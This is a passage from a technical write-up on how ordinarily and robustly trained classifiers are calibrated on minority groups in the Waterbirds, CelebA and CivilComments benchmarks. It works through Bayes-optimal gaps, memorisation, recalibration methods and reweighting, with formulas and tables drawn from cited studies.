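Ignoring the background removes the gap but lowers overall accuracy by 11 points. Garg and colleagues prove that it also gives the lowest worst-group error any single linear classifier can reach in this model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) derives a similar trade-off for a more general Gaussian mixture, where worst-group error grows as the classifier's weights align with the spurious direction and shrinks as they align with the core direction.

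The last two predictors differ by less than one point in overall accuracy, but one has twice the minority gap of the other. A developer who looked only at average accuracy could hardly tell which one a network resembled.

### Why an ideal predictor has a gap too

The Bayes predictor in the middle row uses the two features optimally and is perfectly calibrated over the training mix, yet it is 43 points overconfident on the minority. A simpler example shows where this gap comes from.

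In a set of 2,000 images of birds over land, an ideal predictor might give 100 images a probability of 0.9 for "waterbird" and the other 1,900 a probability of 0.1. These probabilities are exactly right, so 90 of the 100 and 190 of the 1,900 are waterbirds. The predictor's confidence is 90% on every image. It is correct on 90 images in the first group and 1,710 in the second, for a total of 1,800, or 90%.

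| Birds over land | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 280 | 90 | 32.1% | 90% | +57.9 points |
| Landbirds | 1,720 | 1,710 | 99.4% | 90% | −9.4 points |
| All | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Only 32% of the waterbirds get the right label, although no other use of the same information would give better probabilities.

The general formula follows from the same bookkeeping. Let $s$ be the ideal predictor's probability of "waterbird" for an image, and let $\pi$ be the share of waterbirds among the images over land. Of the images with score $s$, a fraction $s$ are waterbirds. If $s$ is below one half, the predictor answers "landbird" with confidence $1-s$ and is wrong on every one of these waterbirds, so each adds $1-s$ to the gap. If $s$ is above one half, it answers "waterbird" with confidence $s$ and is right, so each adds $s-1$.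 Averaging over all the waterbirds gives

$$\text{gap}_{\text{waterbirds}} = \frac{1}{\pi}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[s(1-s)\,\mathbf{1}_{s<1/2}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[s(1-s)\,\mathbf{1}_{s>1/2}\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where the averages run over all images over land, and each indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example this is (0.0855 − 0.0045) / 0.14 = 0.579. The landbirds' gap is the same difference with the opposite sign, divided by $1-\pi$, so the two cancel in the average.

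$s(1-s)$ is the variance of the label among images with score $s$, so it measures how uncertain the label remains given the evidence. If most of the uncertain images look more like landbirds, the classifier confidently mislabels the waterbirds among them, and dividing by $\pi$ makes the gap larger when waterbirds are rare. If every image fully determines its label, $s$ is always 0 or 1 and the gap disappears, however rare waterbirds are.

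*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) proves a related constraint on any calibrated classifier. If a classifier is calibrated on a group, the average probability it gives to the wrong label for each outcome is inversely proportional to the number of examples in the group with that outcome. In the example, these averages are 64.3% for waterbirds and 10.5% for landbirds, a ratio of 1,720 to 280. In the Waterbirds training set, landbirds over land outnumber waterbirds over land by 62 to 1. A classifier that is calibrated on those images and gives the wrong label an average probability of 0.5% on landbirds must therefore give it about 31% on waterbirds.

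### Groups chosen by input and groups chosen by outcome

An ideal predictor has no gap between confidence and accuracy across all birds over land, provided the data has the mix it was built for, because this group is defined by the background, which is part of the input, and not by the label. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, discuss the stricter requirement that a predictor be calibrated on subgroups defined through the input. A predictor can be calibrated overall and still fail this requirement. The Bayes-optimal predictor meets it for every such subgroup and is the only predictor that does so down to single individuals.

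Once sampling noise and a change in the data have been ruled out, calibration error on an attribute group is therefore evidence that the network could have learned to predict better from the information it had. Calibration error on a label-and-attribute group may have the same cause, but it may also reflect uncertainty that no predictor could remove.

Weather and economic forecasters know this problem as the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated an ideal forecast and a deliberately bad one that was always 2.5 units too high. Over all cases, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the ideal forecast and 2.51 for the bad one. Among cases where the outcome was in the top 5%, the bad forecast had the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. Similarly, a classifier that answered "waterbird" for every image with a land background would get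 a perfect score on waterbirds over land.

Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, because an ideal forecast then looks unbiased. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the same advice and adds that forecasters who know they will be judged only on extreme events have a reason to exaggerate the probability of extremes. Similarly, an evaluation that reports only the gap on one label-and-attribute group would reward a classifier for exaggerating the probability of that label.

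### Is the overconfidence an artefact?

A serious objection is that if even an ideal predictor is overconfident on minority groups, the gaps researchers measure there may be a by-product of sorting examples by label, and the classifier may be right to use the background.

*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) defends the use of such features when the input is ambiguous. It compares this to diagnosis, where a positive test means less if the disease is rare among patients with a similar background. For example, if a test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, a positive result adds 4.60 to the log-odds of disease. If one person in a thousand has the disease, the log-odds start at −6.91 and rise to −2.31, which is a 9% chance of being ill. A doctor who ignored how rare the disease is would be far too alarmed by most positive tests. The few patients who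 are ill get a misleadingly low probability, but this is no reason to change the calculation.

The more clearly a photograph shows the bird, the less this defence applies. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the bird's body determines the label in Waterbirds, and the visible hair colour determines it in CelebA. The background or the person's gender adds nothing once the predictor has seen the bird or the hair. If so, $s$ in the formula above is 0 or 1 for every image, and the ideal predictor has no gap in any group. A large gap would then have to come from the way the network learns.

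This is convincing for most of the photographs, though probably not for all. Some birds are small or partly hidden, and "blond" has no sharp boundary. It also matters whether "ideal" refers to the whole image or only to the features a given network has extracted. Suppose a network's bird features fit the Gaussian model and can tell waterbirds from landbirds 91% of the time without the background. If the background is clearly visible and agrees with the label 95% of the time, the best use of those features would still get only 60% of the minority right. The ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence on Waterbirds in 2019 had the same worst-group accuracy. Low minority accuracy alone therefore can't show that a network combines its evidence badly, although it may show that its features are poorer than the image allows.

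Confidence helps separate the two explanations. In this example, the ideal combination would be 60% accurate on the minority but about 83% confident, which is 23 points of overconfidence. A network with the same accuracy and 95% confidence would be overconfident by 35 points, and ambiguous bird features could not explain roughly 12 of those points in this model.

A second reply, which holds even when the birds are hard to see, is that the ideal predictor is ideal only for the mix of groups it was built for. The correlation may not hold where people use the classifier. In the Gaussian model from the earlier table, the Bayes predictor for the training mix is calibrated when 95% of backgrounds agree with the label. If only half agree, as in the Waterbirds test set, its accuracy falls to 67% but its confidence falls only to 88%. It is then about 20 points overconfident over the whole test set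 and on both attribute groups, so this error does not come from sorting by label.

Sun and colleagues accept this point and designed their method to address it. They train a classifier to predict the label and the attribute together, calibrate it, and estimate the new mix of groups from unlabelled data. They then divide each group's predicted probability by its share of the training data and multiply by its estimated share of the new data. If the correlation had disappeared in the log-odds example, this would replace the background's −2.94 with 0 and give the waterbird over land a 73% probability of being a waterbird. On coloured digits and chest X-rays, ordinarily trained classifiers did steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value. Methods that ignore the attribute performed about equally well whatever the correlation, and the adapted classifier outperformed them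 when the correlation was strong in either direction. The correction assumes that images within each label-and-attribute group look the same as before, and it requires attribute labels for training.

A confident wrong answer about a waterbird does the same harm to the classifier's user whichever explanation is right, but the possible fixes differ. Better inputs could help if the images are ambiguous, new group proportions if the correlation has changed, and different training if the classifier learned poorly.

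### What memorisation adds

Unlike the ideal predictor, real networks can fit the exceptions in their training data without learning what makes them waterbirds. In their 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group. On test images, the same networks had the worst-group accuracies of 60.0% and 41.1% mentioned earlier. Those figures are dated, but they show that high training accuracy on a group doesn't guarantee high test accuracy on it. Measured by training loss, those networks were almost perfect on the 56 waterbirds over land.

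Puli and colleagues reproduced this in a linear model small enough to analyse. Each example had one shortcut feature, one feature that determined the label perfectly, and 298 noise features. The shortcut matched the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large as the perfect feature. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, the model classified about 90% of the examples correctly when the shortcut matched, but only about 30% when it did not.

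When a linear model can separate the classes completely, gradient descent on the usual loss moves towards the max-margin solution, the one with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Because the shortcut is large, a small weight on it handles 90% of the examples. The model can fit the exceptions by memorising their noise. Each exception has its own random pattern, and adding that pattern to the weights raises the exception's margin in proportion to the number of noise features, here about 300. The effect on any other example is random and grows only with the square root of that number, here about 17. Memorising a few patterns therefore adds less to the overall size of the weights than putting a large weight on the perfect feature. Puli and colleagues prove that training can favour the shortcut in this way even when the model has fewer parameters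 than training examples.

A new exception has a different noise pattern, so the memorised correction no longer helps, the shortcut outweighs the perfect feature, and the model gets the example wrong. The training loss can explain why it does so with high confidence. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by enlarging all its weights. Doubling them turns log-odds of 3 into 6, or 95% confidence into 99.8%, without changing any answers. The final training loss in the experiment was around $10^{-9}$, which corresponds to log-odds of about 21. For the ideal predictor in the Gaussian model, the exceptions limited the background's contribution to 2.94, because a larger contribution would have added more loss on the exceptions than it removed on the other examples. A network that has memorised its exceptions makes no errors on them in training, so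 this limit disappears.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) isolates the role of memorisation by removing the noise from a linear model. If the examples have no individual features to memorise, ERM ends up relying on the core feature. If they do, and the shortcut is easy enough to learn, the predicted label on new examples almost always follows the spurious attribute. The paper says the model "confidently predicts" the attribute, but the theorem only covers which label the model predicts. The high probability comes from the size of the logits.

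Bayat and colleagues also measured memorisation in Waterbirds by how much a network's probability for a training image's correct label changes when that image is left out of training. They approximated this change because retraining for every image would take too much computation. The scores were higher for minority images than for majority ones, as one would expect if the network had learned many of the exceptions individually.

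*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern inside a ResNet-50, though that network was far from memorising everything.

| Waterbirds group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

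Accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points from training to test in the minority groups and by less than 1.5 points in the others. The researchers then switched off up to three of the network's channels with the largest weights or gradients. This changed training accuracy by at most 2.2 points in the majority groups but by up to 12.0 points in the minority groups, which is equal to 22 of the 184 landbirds over water. Test accuracy on the minority changed much less, which suggests that these channels mostly stored particular training images. But the network misclassified more than half of the landbirds over water even in training, so memorisation can explain only part of its errors.

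The experiments of Sagawa and colleagues are consistent with this. When they stopped ERM training on Waterbirds before the network could memorise the exceptions, its worst-group accuracy was 7.1% in training and 6.7% at test. With a strong penalty on large weights, the figures were 35.7% and 21.3%. Without memorisation, these networks got most of the minority wrong even in training, whereas the linear model of Bayat and colleagues might suggest that they would learn to rely on the bird.

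A network can make confident errors without memorising training examples. If it used only the background, and its probabilities matched the Waterbirds training counts, it would be 98.4% confident in "landbird" for any bird over land. For any bird over water, it would be 85.2% confident in "waterbird", because exceptions are more common there. If it also memorised those exceptions, the training loss would no longer penalise confidence above 85% for other birds over water. Memorisation could therefore raise confidence more for new landbirds over water than for new waterbirds over land.

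## How large the gap is in ordinarily trained models

Hansen and colleagues provide the most direct measurements, from a study of how often ordinary networks need extra correction to be calibrated on many groups at once. Their experiments include CelebA hair colour and CivilComments, but not Waterbirds. On those two datasets, ERM networks had an overall ECE between 0.8% and 2.1%, and ECE on the worst group was roughly three to four times as high. The study used only attribute groups, so it did not measure calibration separately for blond men. For blond men, and for waterbirds over land, the main evidence is accuracy, which puts bounds on the gap but does not determine its exact size.

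### The groups and the models

The 18 CelebA groups are men, women, and 16 sets of people who share one other annotated attribute: arched eyebrows, bangs, big lips, chubbiness, a double chin, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, a slightly open mouth, an oval face, pale skin, a receding hairline, a smile, straight hair, wavy hair, a hat, or youth. The groups overlap heavily and range in size from 8,701 photographs (pale skin) to 156,734 (young people), out of 202,599. The share who are blond ranges from 1.7% of people in hats to 24.6% of people with pale skin, and is 2.1% among men and 23.9% among women. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) uses the same groups and calls them "single-attribute groups".

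For CivilComments, Hansen and colleagues used 13 groups: the eight identities from *WILDS* and the complements of five of them, such as all comments that do not mention Muslims. Each complement covers 85% to 97% of the comments, so its calibration can hardly differ much from the overall figure, and the worst group is almost certainly one of the eight identities. These range in size from 8,448 comments that mention Black people (36.4% toxic) to 33,113 that mention women (14.0% toxic).

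The experiments used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Results are averages over three runs, which used the same test set but different random splits of the remaining data. The test sets hold about 40,500 faces and 89,600 comments, and the smallest group in each has about 1,700 examples. Chance therefore affects these calibration estimates much less than it does for the 170 or so blond men. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gave nine faces in ten a probability close to 0 or 1, its measured ECE on a group of 1,700 would still be about one percentage point because of chance.

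The two CelebA models were a ResNet-50, trained from scratch for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), and a vision transformer (ViT), pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned for 10 epochs. The CivilComments model was DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, also fine-tuned for 10 epochs. None of this training balanced the groups or gave extra weight to any of them.

ECE in these experiments uses ten bins of width 0.1 and compares the predicted probability of the positive label ("blond" or "toxic") with how often that label occurs. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so a worst-group ECE of 6.5% on CivilComments could mean that the toxicity probabilities are too high, too low, or a mix of the two at different scores. Hansen and colleagues also computed a smoothed ECE that avoids fixed bins, and it gave nearly the same results for these networks. The largest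 difference was for DistilBERT, whose worst-group ECE fell from 6.5% to 6.0%.

### Overall and worst-group ECE

Hansen and colleagues compared the uncorrected networks with five kinds of recalibration. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression use only the score. The other two also use group membership. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues finds a group and a range of scores where the average prediction differs from the observed frequency by more than a set tolerance, shifts those predictions, and repeats until no such cases remain. The newer family of algorithms by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao treats the task as a game in which one player adjusts the predictions and the other searches for the group with the largest error.

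Each cell in the table gives overall ECE, then worst-group ECE, then accuracy, all in percent.

| Recalibration | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT | CivilComments, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.8 / 2.8 / 94.5 | 1.6 / 6.9 / 92.0 | 2.1 / 6.5 / 91.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.7 / 4.6 / 93.3 | 2.8 / 7.2 / 91.7 | 2.5 / 4.4 / 91.4 |
| Platt scaling | 0.5 / 3.7 / 93.5 | 0.9 / 4.7 / 92.4 | 0.4 / 4.7 / 91.5 |
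| Isotonic regression | 0.3 / 5.1 / 93.3 | 0.5 / 5.7 / 92.2 | 0.2 / 3.2 / 91.6 |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 0.6 / 2.4 / 93.4 | 0.8 / 3.1 / 92.6 | 1.3 / 4.7 / 91.5 |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | 0.6 / 3.2 / 93.4 | 0.6 / 3.8 / 92.5 | 0.4 / 4.3 / 91.5 |

The ResNet-50 was already close to calibrated on all 18 groups. Its worst-group ECE was 2.8%, of which perhaps one percentage point was due to chance. No method clearly improved on this, since the best result, 2.4%, was within the variation between runs. The ViT and DistilBERT had more room for improvement. Using group membership reduced the ViT's worst-group ECE from 6.9% to 3.1%.

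Isotonic regression had the lowest overall ECE for all three networks, between 0.2% and 0.5%. It did not have the lowest worst-group ECE for either CelebA network, and for the ResNet-50 it had the highest of the six rows. Worst-group ECE was three to four times overall ECE before recalibration and 11 to 17 times overall ECE after isotonic regression. This would be expected if the method removes the error the groups share and leaves the differences between them. A developer choosing by overall ECE alone would have picked isotonic regression for all three networks, which was a good choice for DistilBERT and apparently a poor one for the ResNet-50.

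For DistilBERT, isotonic regression cut worst-group ECE from 6.5% to 3.2% without using group membership. Comments mentioning the worst-calibrated identities must therefore have shared much of their score-dependent error with other comments.

The same dataset can give a much wider gap. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* used a different sample of comments and smaller identity groups, and found an ECE of 0.013 overall but as high as 0.144 for one identity.

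Hansen and colleagues concluded that researchers have generally underestimated how well ordinary training calibrates a network across groups. On tabular data such as census and bank records, they found that algorithms that use group membership gave no significant improvement over plain neural networks. On images and text, these algorithms helped, but usually by less than five points. Their conclusion seems fair for attribute groups of this size.

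### Why temperature scaling raised the error

Temperature scaling is supposed to lower ECE, but in the table overall ECE was higher with it for all three networks. On CelebA, worst-group ECE was higher too. These results are mostly not evidence that the method damages calibration, because the rows differ in more than the recalibration.

Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, yet the ResNet-50 was 94.5% accurate without scaling and 93.3% accurate with it. So the scaled network must be different from the one in the first row.

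The difference is in the training data. Hansen and colleagues gave every method the same total amount of data. ERM trains on all of it, but recalibration needs held-out examples, so for the other rows they set aside 20% or 40% of the training set and trained the network on the rest. On CelebA, that leaves about 97,000 or 73,000 faces instead of 122,000. They did not retune the training settings for the smaller sets, which they acknowledge as a limitation. All five recalibrated versions of the ResNet-50 have an accuracy between 93.3% and 93.5%, which fits this explanation. Isotonic regression's high worst-group ECE on that network may partly have the same cause.

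They tried the temperature that minimises log loss on the held-out examples, along with 20 fixed values from 0.2 to 4.0 in steps of 0.2, and kept whichever did best on the validation set. For the algorithms that use group membership, "best" meant the lowest worst-group calibration error, and they probably used the same criterion here. If so, they didn't choose the temperature to minimise overall ECE.

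Choosing a temperature for the worst group can easily raise the overall calibration error. In the earlier example with 950 majority and 50 minority images, the unscaled network had an overall ECE of 4.2%. The temperature that minimizes the larger of the two group gaps lowers confidence to 74%. This makes the network underconfident by 24 points on the majority group and overconfident by 24 points on the minority group, and raises overall ECE to 21.6%.

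DistilBERT's results look like a mild version of this. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the smaller training set probably did little harm. Its worst-group ECE fell from 6.5% to 4.4%, while its overall ECE rose from 2.1% to 2.5%. If the network was initially overconfident by about 2.1 points on average, a temperature that lowered its confidence by 4.6 points would leave it 2.5 points underconfident. The overall ECE would barely change even though the error had switched direction. The same shift would have brought a group that was 6.5 points overconfident down to 1.9 points, not 4.4, so either the shift was smaller on that group or another group became the worst.

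The ResNet-50 needs a different explanation, because its worst-group ECE rose too, from 2.8% to 4.6%. The fixed temperatures included 1.0, which leaves the network unchanged. If Hansen and colleagues chose by worst-group error, they would have picked another temperature only if it did at least as well on the validation set. The network trained on less data therefore probably had a worst-group ECE of 4.6% or more before scaling, or else the chosen temperature worked less well on the test set than on the validation set. The ViT's rise from 6.9% to 7.2% is much smaller than the variation between runs, so it needs no explanation.

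Less training data can't fully explain every case in which calibration error rose after temperature scaling. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* also tested a ResNet on CelebA, where accuracy was 94.38% with and without temperature scaling, as expected if both used the same network. Overall ECE still rose from 1.01% to 1.54%, and the paper's maxECE, which is probably the same maximum over groups, rose from 3.40% to 4.80%. Fitting a temperature minimises log loss, not ECE, so a network whose ECE is already about 1% has little room to improve and can get worse.

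In both studies, the uncorrected ResNet has an overall ECE of about 1% and a worst-group ECE of about 3%. Neither study gives a reason to expect temperature scaling to close that gap on CelebA.

### What the attribute groups leave out

None of these figures is for blond men alone. Blond men are counted among all men, where non-blond men outnumber them 47 to 1, and in whichever other groups their glasses, hats or smiles put them. Hansen and colleagues describe hair colour as a difficult case for certain groups that depend on the label, because of spurious correlations.

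Hansen and colleagues used only groups that someone could identify from available attributes without knowing the label, which rules out groups such as the blond men in CelebA. They did this because, as they point out, for almost any imperfect classifier someone can construct a group on which it is badly calibrated, such as the set of all examples it gets wrong. Accuracy on that set is zero, so in a two-class task the gap is at least 50 points. Requiring calibration on such a set amounts to requiring a perfect classifier. The study also excluded groups with less than 0.5% of the data, but the roughly 1,750 blond men are 0.9% of CelebA and would have met that threshold.

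Blond men are a less artificial group than "all the mistakes", since anyone can recognise a blond man in a photograph. But membership still depends on the label, so a low ECE on all men can hide severe overconfidence on blond men. Suppose a classifier ignored hair and gave every man a 2.1% probability of being blond. Since 2.1% of men are blond, its ECE on men would be zero. But it would label every blond man "not blond" with 97.9% confidence, and its accuracy on them would be zero, giving a signed gap of +97.9 points.

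Blond men are 2.1% of the men, so their errors can add at most 2.1 points to the men's ECE, even if the network gives each of them zero probability of being blond. The ResNet-50's worst-group ECE of 2.8% is therefore compatible with any gap on blond men from zero to nearly 100 points.

CivilComments is less imbalanced. Toxic comments make up 11% to 36% of those that mention each identity, so a large error on the toxic ones would be easier to notice. But only 11% of comments that mention Christians are toxic, so the ECE on all of them is still a poor measure of calibration on the toxic ones.

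### Blond men and waterbirds over land

Published work does not seem to report ECE or mean confidence for ordinarily trained networks on each label-and-attribute group of Waterbirds and CelebA, with or without temperature scaling, even though researchers have used both benchmarks for years to study this kind of failure. Papers on robust training normally report worst-group accuracy, and when they report calibration, they tend to give one figure for the whole test set.

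If accuracy on a group is $a$, the signed gap is at least $0.5 - a$, whatever the temperature, and at most $1 - a$, which it would reach if the network were 100% confident on every example in the group. The CelebA network of Sagawa and colleagues classified blond men with 41.1% accuracy, so its gap on that group is between 8.9 and 58.9 percentage points.

Other studies report different accuracies for ERM. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) trained only a final layer on a frozen ResNet-50 and got 41.6% on CelebA and 51.0% on Waterbirds. These are lower than the published accuracies they cite, 47.2% and 72.6%, which they attribute partly to their deliberately simple training setup. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports 44.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on Waterbirds. *Towards Group Robustness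 in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports 60% for the minority images in Waterbirds. The table adds the two studies that chose their training settings more carefully and gives the limits that follow from each accuracy.

| Benchmark | ERM result from | Worst-group accuracy | Lowest possible gap | Highest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues | 41.1% | +8.9 points | +58.9 points |
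| CelebA | Octadion and colleagues | 41.6% | +8.4 points | +58.4 points |
| CelebA | *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* | 44.9% | +5.1 points | +55.1 points |
| CelebA | Yang and colleagues | 57.6% | −7.6 points | +42.4 points |
| CelebA | Idrissi and colleagues | 79.7% | −29.7 points | +20.3 points |
| Waterbirds | Octadion and colleagues | 51.0% | −1.0 points | +49.0 points |
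| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | 60.0% | −10.0 points | +40.0 points |
| Waterbirds | Yang and colleagues | 69.1% | −19.1 points | +30.9 points |
| Waterbirds | *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* | 70.7% | −20.7 points | +29.3 points |
| Waterbirds | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | −35.5 points | +14.5 points |

The floor exists only when accuracy is below 50%, which in this table happens on CelebA and never on Waterbirds. Better training settings are enough to remove it on CelebA too. The CelebA estimate is also imprecise because the test set has only 180 blond men, according to *SAGE* (2026). With that many images, an accuracy of 41.1% has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the floor for blond men in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 16 points. For the 642 test images of waterbirds over land, the standard error at 60% accuracy is only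 1.9 points.

Some ordinary training runs have much higher floors, even on Waterbirds. In the experiment by You and colleagues, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 35.7% of the test images of landbirds over water, so the floor for that group is 14.3 points. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM training early, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, so the floor is 43.3 points. Across four pretrained networks and both datasets, Octadion and colleagues found worst-group accuracies for ERM from 20% to 84%, so the floors range from 30 points to zero.

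The CelebA network's gap on blond men would be at the minimum of 8.9 points only if its confidence were about 50% on practically every one of them, including those it classifies correctly. At an average confidence of 75%, halfway between 50% and 100%, the gap would be 33.9 points. A network trained until it fits almost all its training examples is more likely to have a gap above 33.9 points, since such training raises confidence.

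A rough estimate of a network's gap on the worst group is its average accuracy minus its worst-group accuracy. This assumes that the network has been recalibrated so that its mean confidence matches its average accuracy, and that it is equally confident on every group. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* reports worst-group accuracy and two averages, one weighting groups by their training proportions and one weighting them equally.

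| Benchmark | Average accuracy, training mix | Average accuracy, equal groups | Worst-group accuracy | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 95.3% | 81.2% | 44.9% | +50.4 or +36.3 points |
| Waterbirds | 98.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% | +27.4 or +17.4 points |

The first estimate in each row uses a temperature fitted to the training mix, and the second uses one fitted to equal groups. Both are probably too high, because networks tend to be somewhat less confident when the background doesn't match the bird. In the earlier worked example, halving the margin on the minority images reduced their gap from 45.6 to 35.2 points. A comparable reduction here would still leave gaps of more than ten points on Waterbirds and more than twenty-five on CelebA. These estimates depend on an assumption about confidence, and someone with the trained networks could quickly measure the gaps instead.

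The measured gap also depends on which probability is scored. Multicalibration studies usually score the probability of the positive label instead of confidence in the predicted class. Every blond man has the label "blond", so errors can never cancel, and ECE is the average probability that the network gives to "not blond". That probability is at least 50% for each blond man the network misclassifies. At 41.1% accuracy, ECE is therefore at least 58.9% × 0.5, or more than 29%, while the signed gap in confidence is at least 8.9 points. At 60% accuracy on waterbirds over land, this ECE would be at least 20%, while the signed gap could be zero. Two studies of the same network and the same 180 photographs of blond men could correctly report figures more than 20 points apart.

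### A few points or tens of points

The next table shows the measured figures beside the derived ones. The CivilComments figures cover all comments that share an attribute, toxic and non-toxic together.

| Benchmark | Examples scored | Figure for ERM | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Whole test set | ECE 0.8% (ResNet-50), 1.6% (ViT) | Measured |
| CelebA | Worst of 18 attribute groups | ECE 2.8% (ResNet-50), 6.9% (ViT) | Measured |
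| CelebA | Blond men | Signed gap of at least +8.9 points | Derived from 41.1% accuracy |
| CelebA | Blond men | Signed gap of about +36 to +50 points | Derived, assuming equal confidence on all groups |
| CivilComments | Whole test set | ECE 2.1% | Measured |
| CivilComments | Worst of 13 attribute groups | ECE 6.5% | Measured |
| Waterbirds | Worst label-and-attribute group | Signed gap between −10 and +40 points | Derived from 60.0% accuracy |
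| Waterbirds | Worst label-and-attribute group | Signed gap of about +17 to +27 points | Derived, assuming equal confidence on all groups |

The small figures and the large ones come from different networks, but one network could easily produce both. If a network were 50 points overconfident on blond men and 1.1 points underconfident on all other men, its average gap on men would be about zero, because other men outnumber blond men 47 to 1. Some of the 50 points might also come from grouping people by a label that is unclear in the photograph, which would make even an ideal predictor look overconfident on blond men.

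The relevant figure depends on what the user already knows. Someone who has a photograph of a man, doesn't know his hair colour and gets the answer "not blond, 98%" can rely on the small figure, as long as blond men are as rare among the photographs as in the test set. A blond man who wants to know how often the classifier will be confidently wrong about him needs the large figure.

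## What robust training does to calibration on the worst group

A classifier's overconfidence on a group cannot exceed its error rate there, so robust training lowers this limit when it raises worst-group accuracy. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 62.6% to 90.4%, lowering the limit from 37.4 to 9.6 percentage points. But it raised overall ECE from 3.3% to 8.9%. A study that measured ECE separately for each identity in CivilComments found that neither reweighting nor group DRO lowered the worst per-identity ECE.

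Robust training changes a model's probabilities by fitting them to a different mix of groups and by putting large weights on a few examples, which the model may memorise.

### Fitting a different mix of groups

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the photographs that look a certain way show blond people. If training gives weight $w_1$ to the blond people among them and $w_0$ to the others, the probability $q$ that minimises the weighted log loss satisfies

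$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{w_1}{w_0}$$

Reweighting weights each training example in inverse proportion to the size of its group. CelebA's training set has 48 non-blond men for every blond man, so reweighting adds log 48, or 3.88, to the log-odds of "blond" for every man. If 10% of the men who look a certain way are blond, the reweighted model gives each of them an 84% probability of being blond. For women, the same 10% becomes 26%, because the ratio of non-blond to blond is smaller among them. Predictions for clear photographs hardly change, with a man's probability of being blond rising from 0.01% to about 0.5%. Group DRO follows the same formula but finds its weights during training.

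These probabilities are right for a population in which all four groups are equally common, so whether they suit a test set depends on its mix of groups. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists the test counts for all three datasets. The next table uses these counts to show how far an ideal predictor for each training mix would be from calibrated on the test set, measured in log-odds. A positive number means that the probability of the label is too high.

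| Label | Attribute | Ideal predictor for the original training mix | Ideal predictor for equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | land background | −2.89 | +1.24 |
| Waterbird | water background | +2.99 | +1.24 |
| Blond | man | −0.14 | +3.73 |
| Blond | woman | +0.23 | +1.37 |
| Toxic | identity named | −0.02 | +1.61 |
| Toxic | no identity named | 0.00 | +2.45 |

The Waterbirds test set pairs each kind of bird equally with land and water, so balancing the groups during training brings the training mix closer to the test mix. On CelebA and CivilComments, the test mix already resembles the original training mix, so balancing makes the two differ more. Robust training should therefore lower overall ECE on Waterbirds and raise it on the other two datasets.

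Adding a constant offset to the log-odds would undo the shift, but it would also undo some of the gain in worst-group accuracy, because the man with the 84% probability would go back to 10% and the label "not blond". In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2025) use this kind of adjustment to trade average accuracy against worst-group accuracy, scaling each class's score by its own factor without retraining. A user could also keep the robust model's labels and correct only its probabilities. The man would then be labelled "blond" with an accurate probability of 10%, which would confuse anyone who expects a classifier to give the more likely answer.

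### Large weights on few examples

In Waterbirds, reweighting makes each of the 56 waterbirds on land count 62 times as much as a landbird on land. If the network memorises those 56 images, their loss is close to zero whatever their weight. *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* notes that such weights eventually stop affecting networks that fit their training data perfectly. The score shift can then be smaller than the formula predicts.

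This is why robust training usually needs a way to prevent memorisation. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced Waterbirds, reports that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points when combined with strong regularisation, such as early stopping or a penalty on large weights. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that on several datasets, reweighted models performed worse as training went on, and it used early stopping for most of its group DRO results.

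The two effects should be distinguishable in a model's probabilities, because a change in the training mix raises the probability of the rarer label on all inputs, while memorisation pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1.

### Overall ECE in a large benchmark

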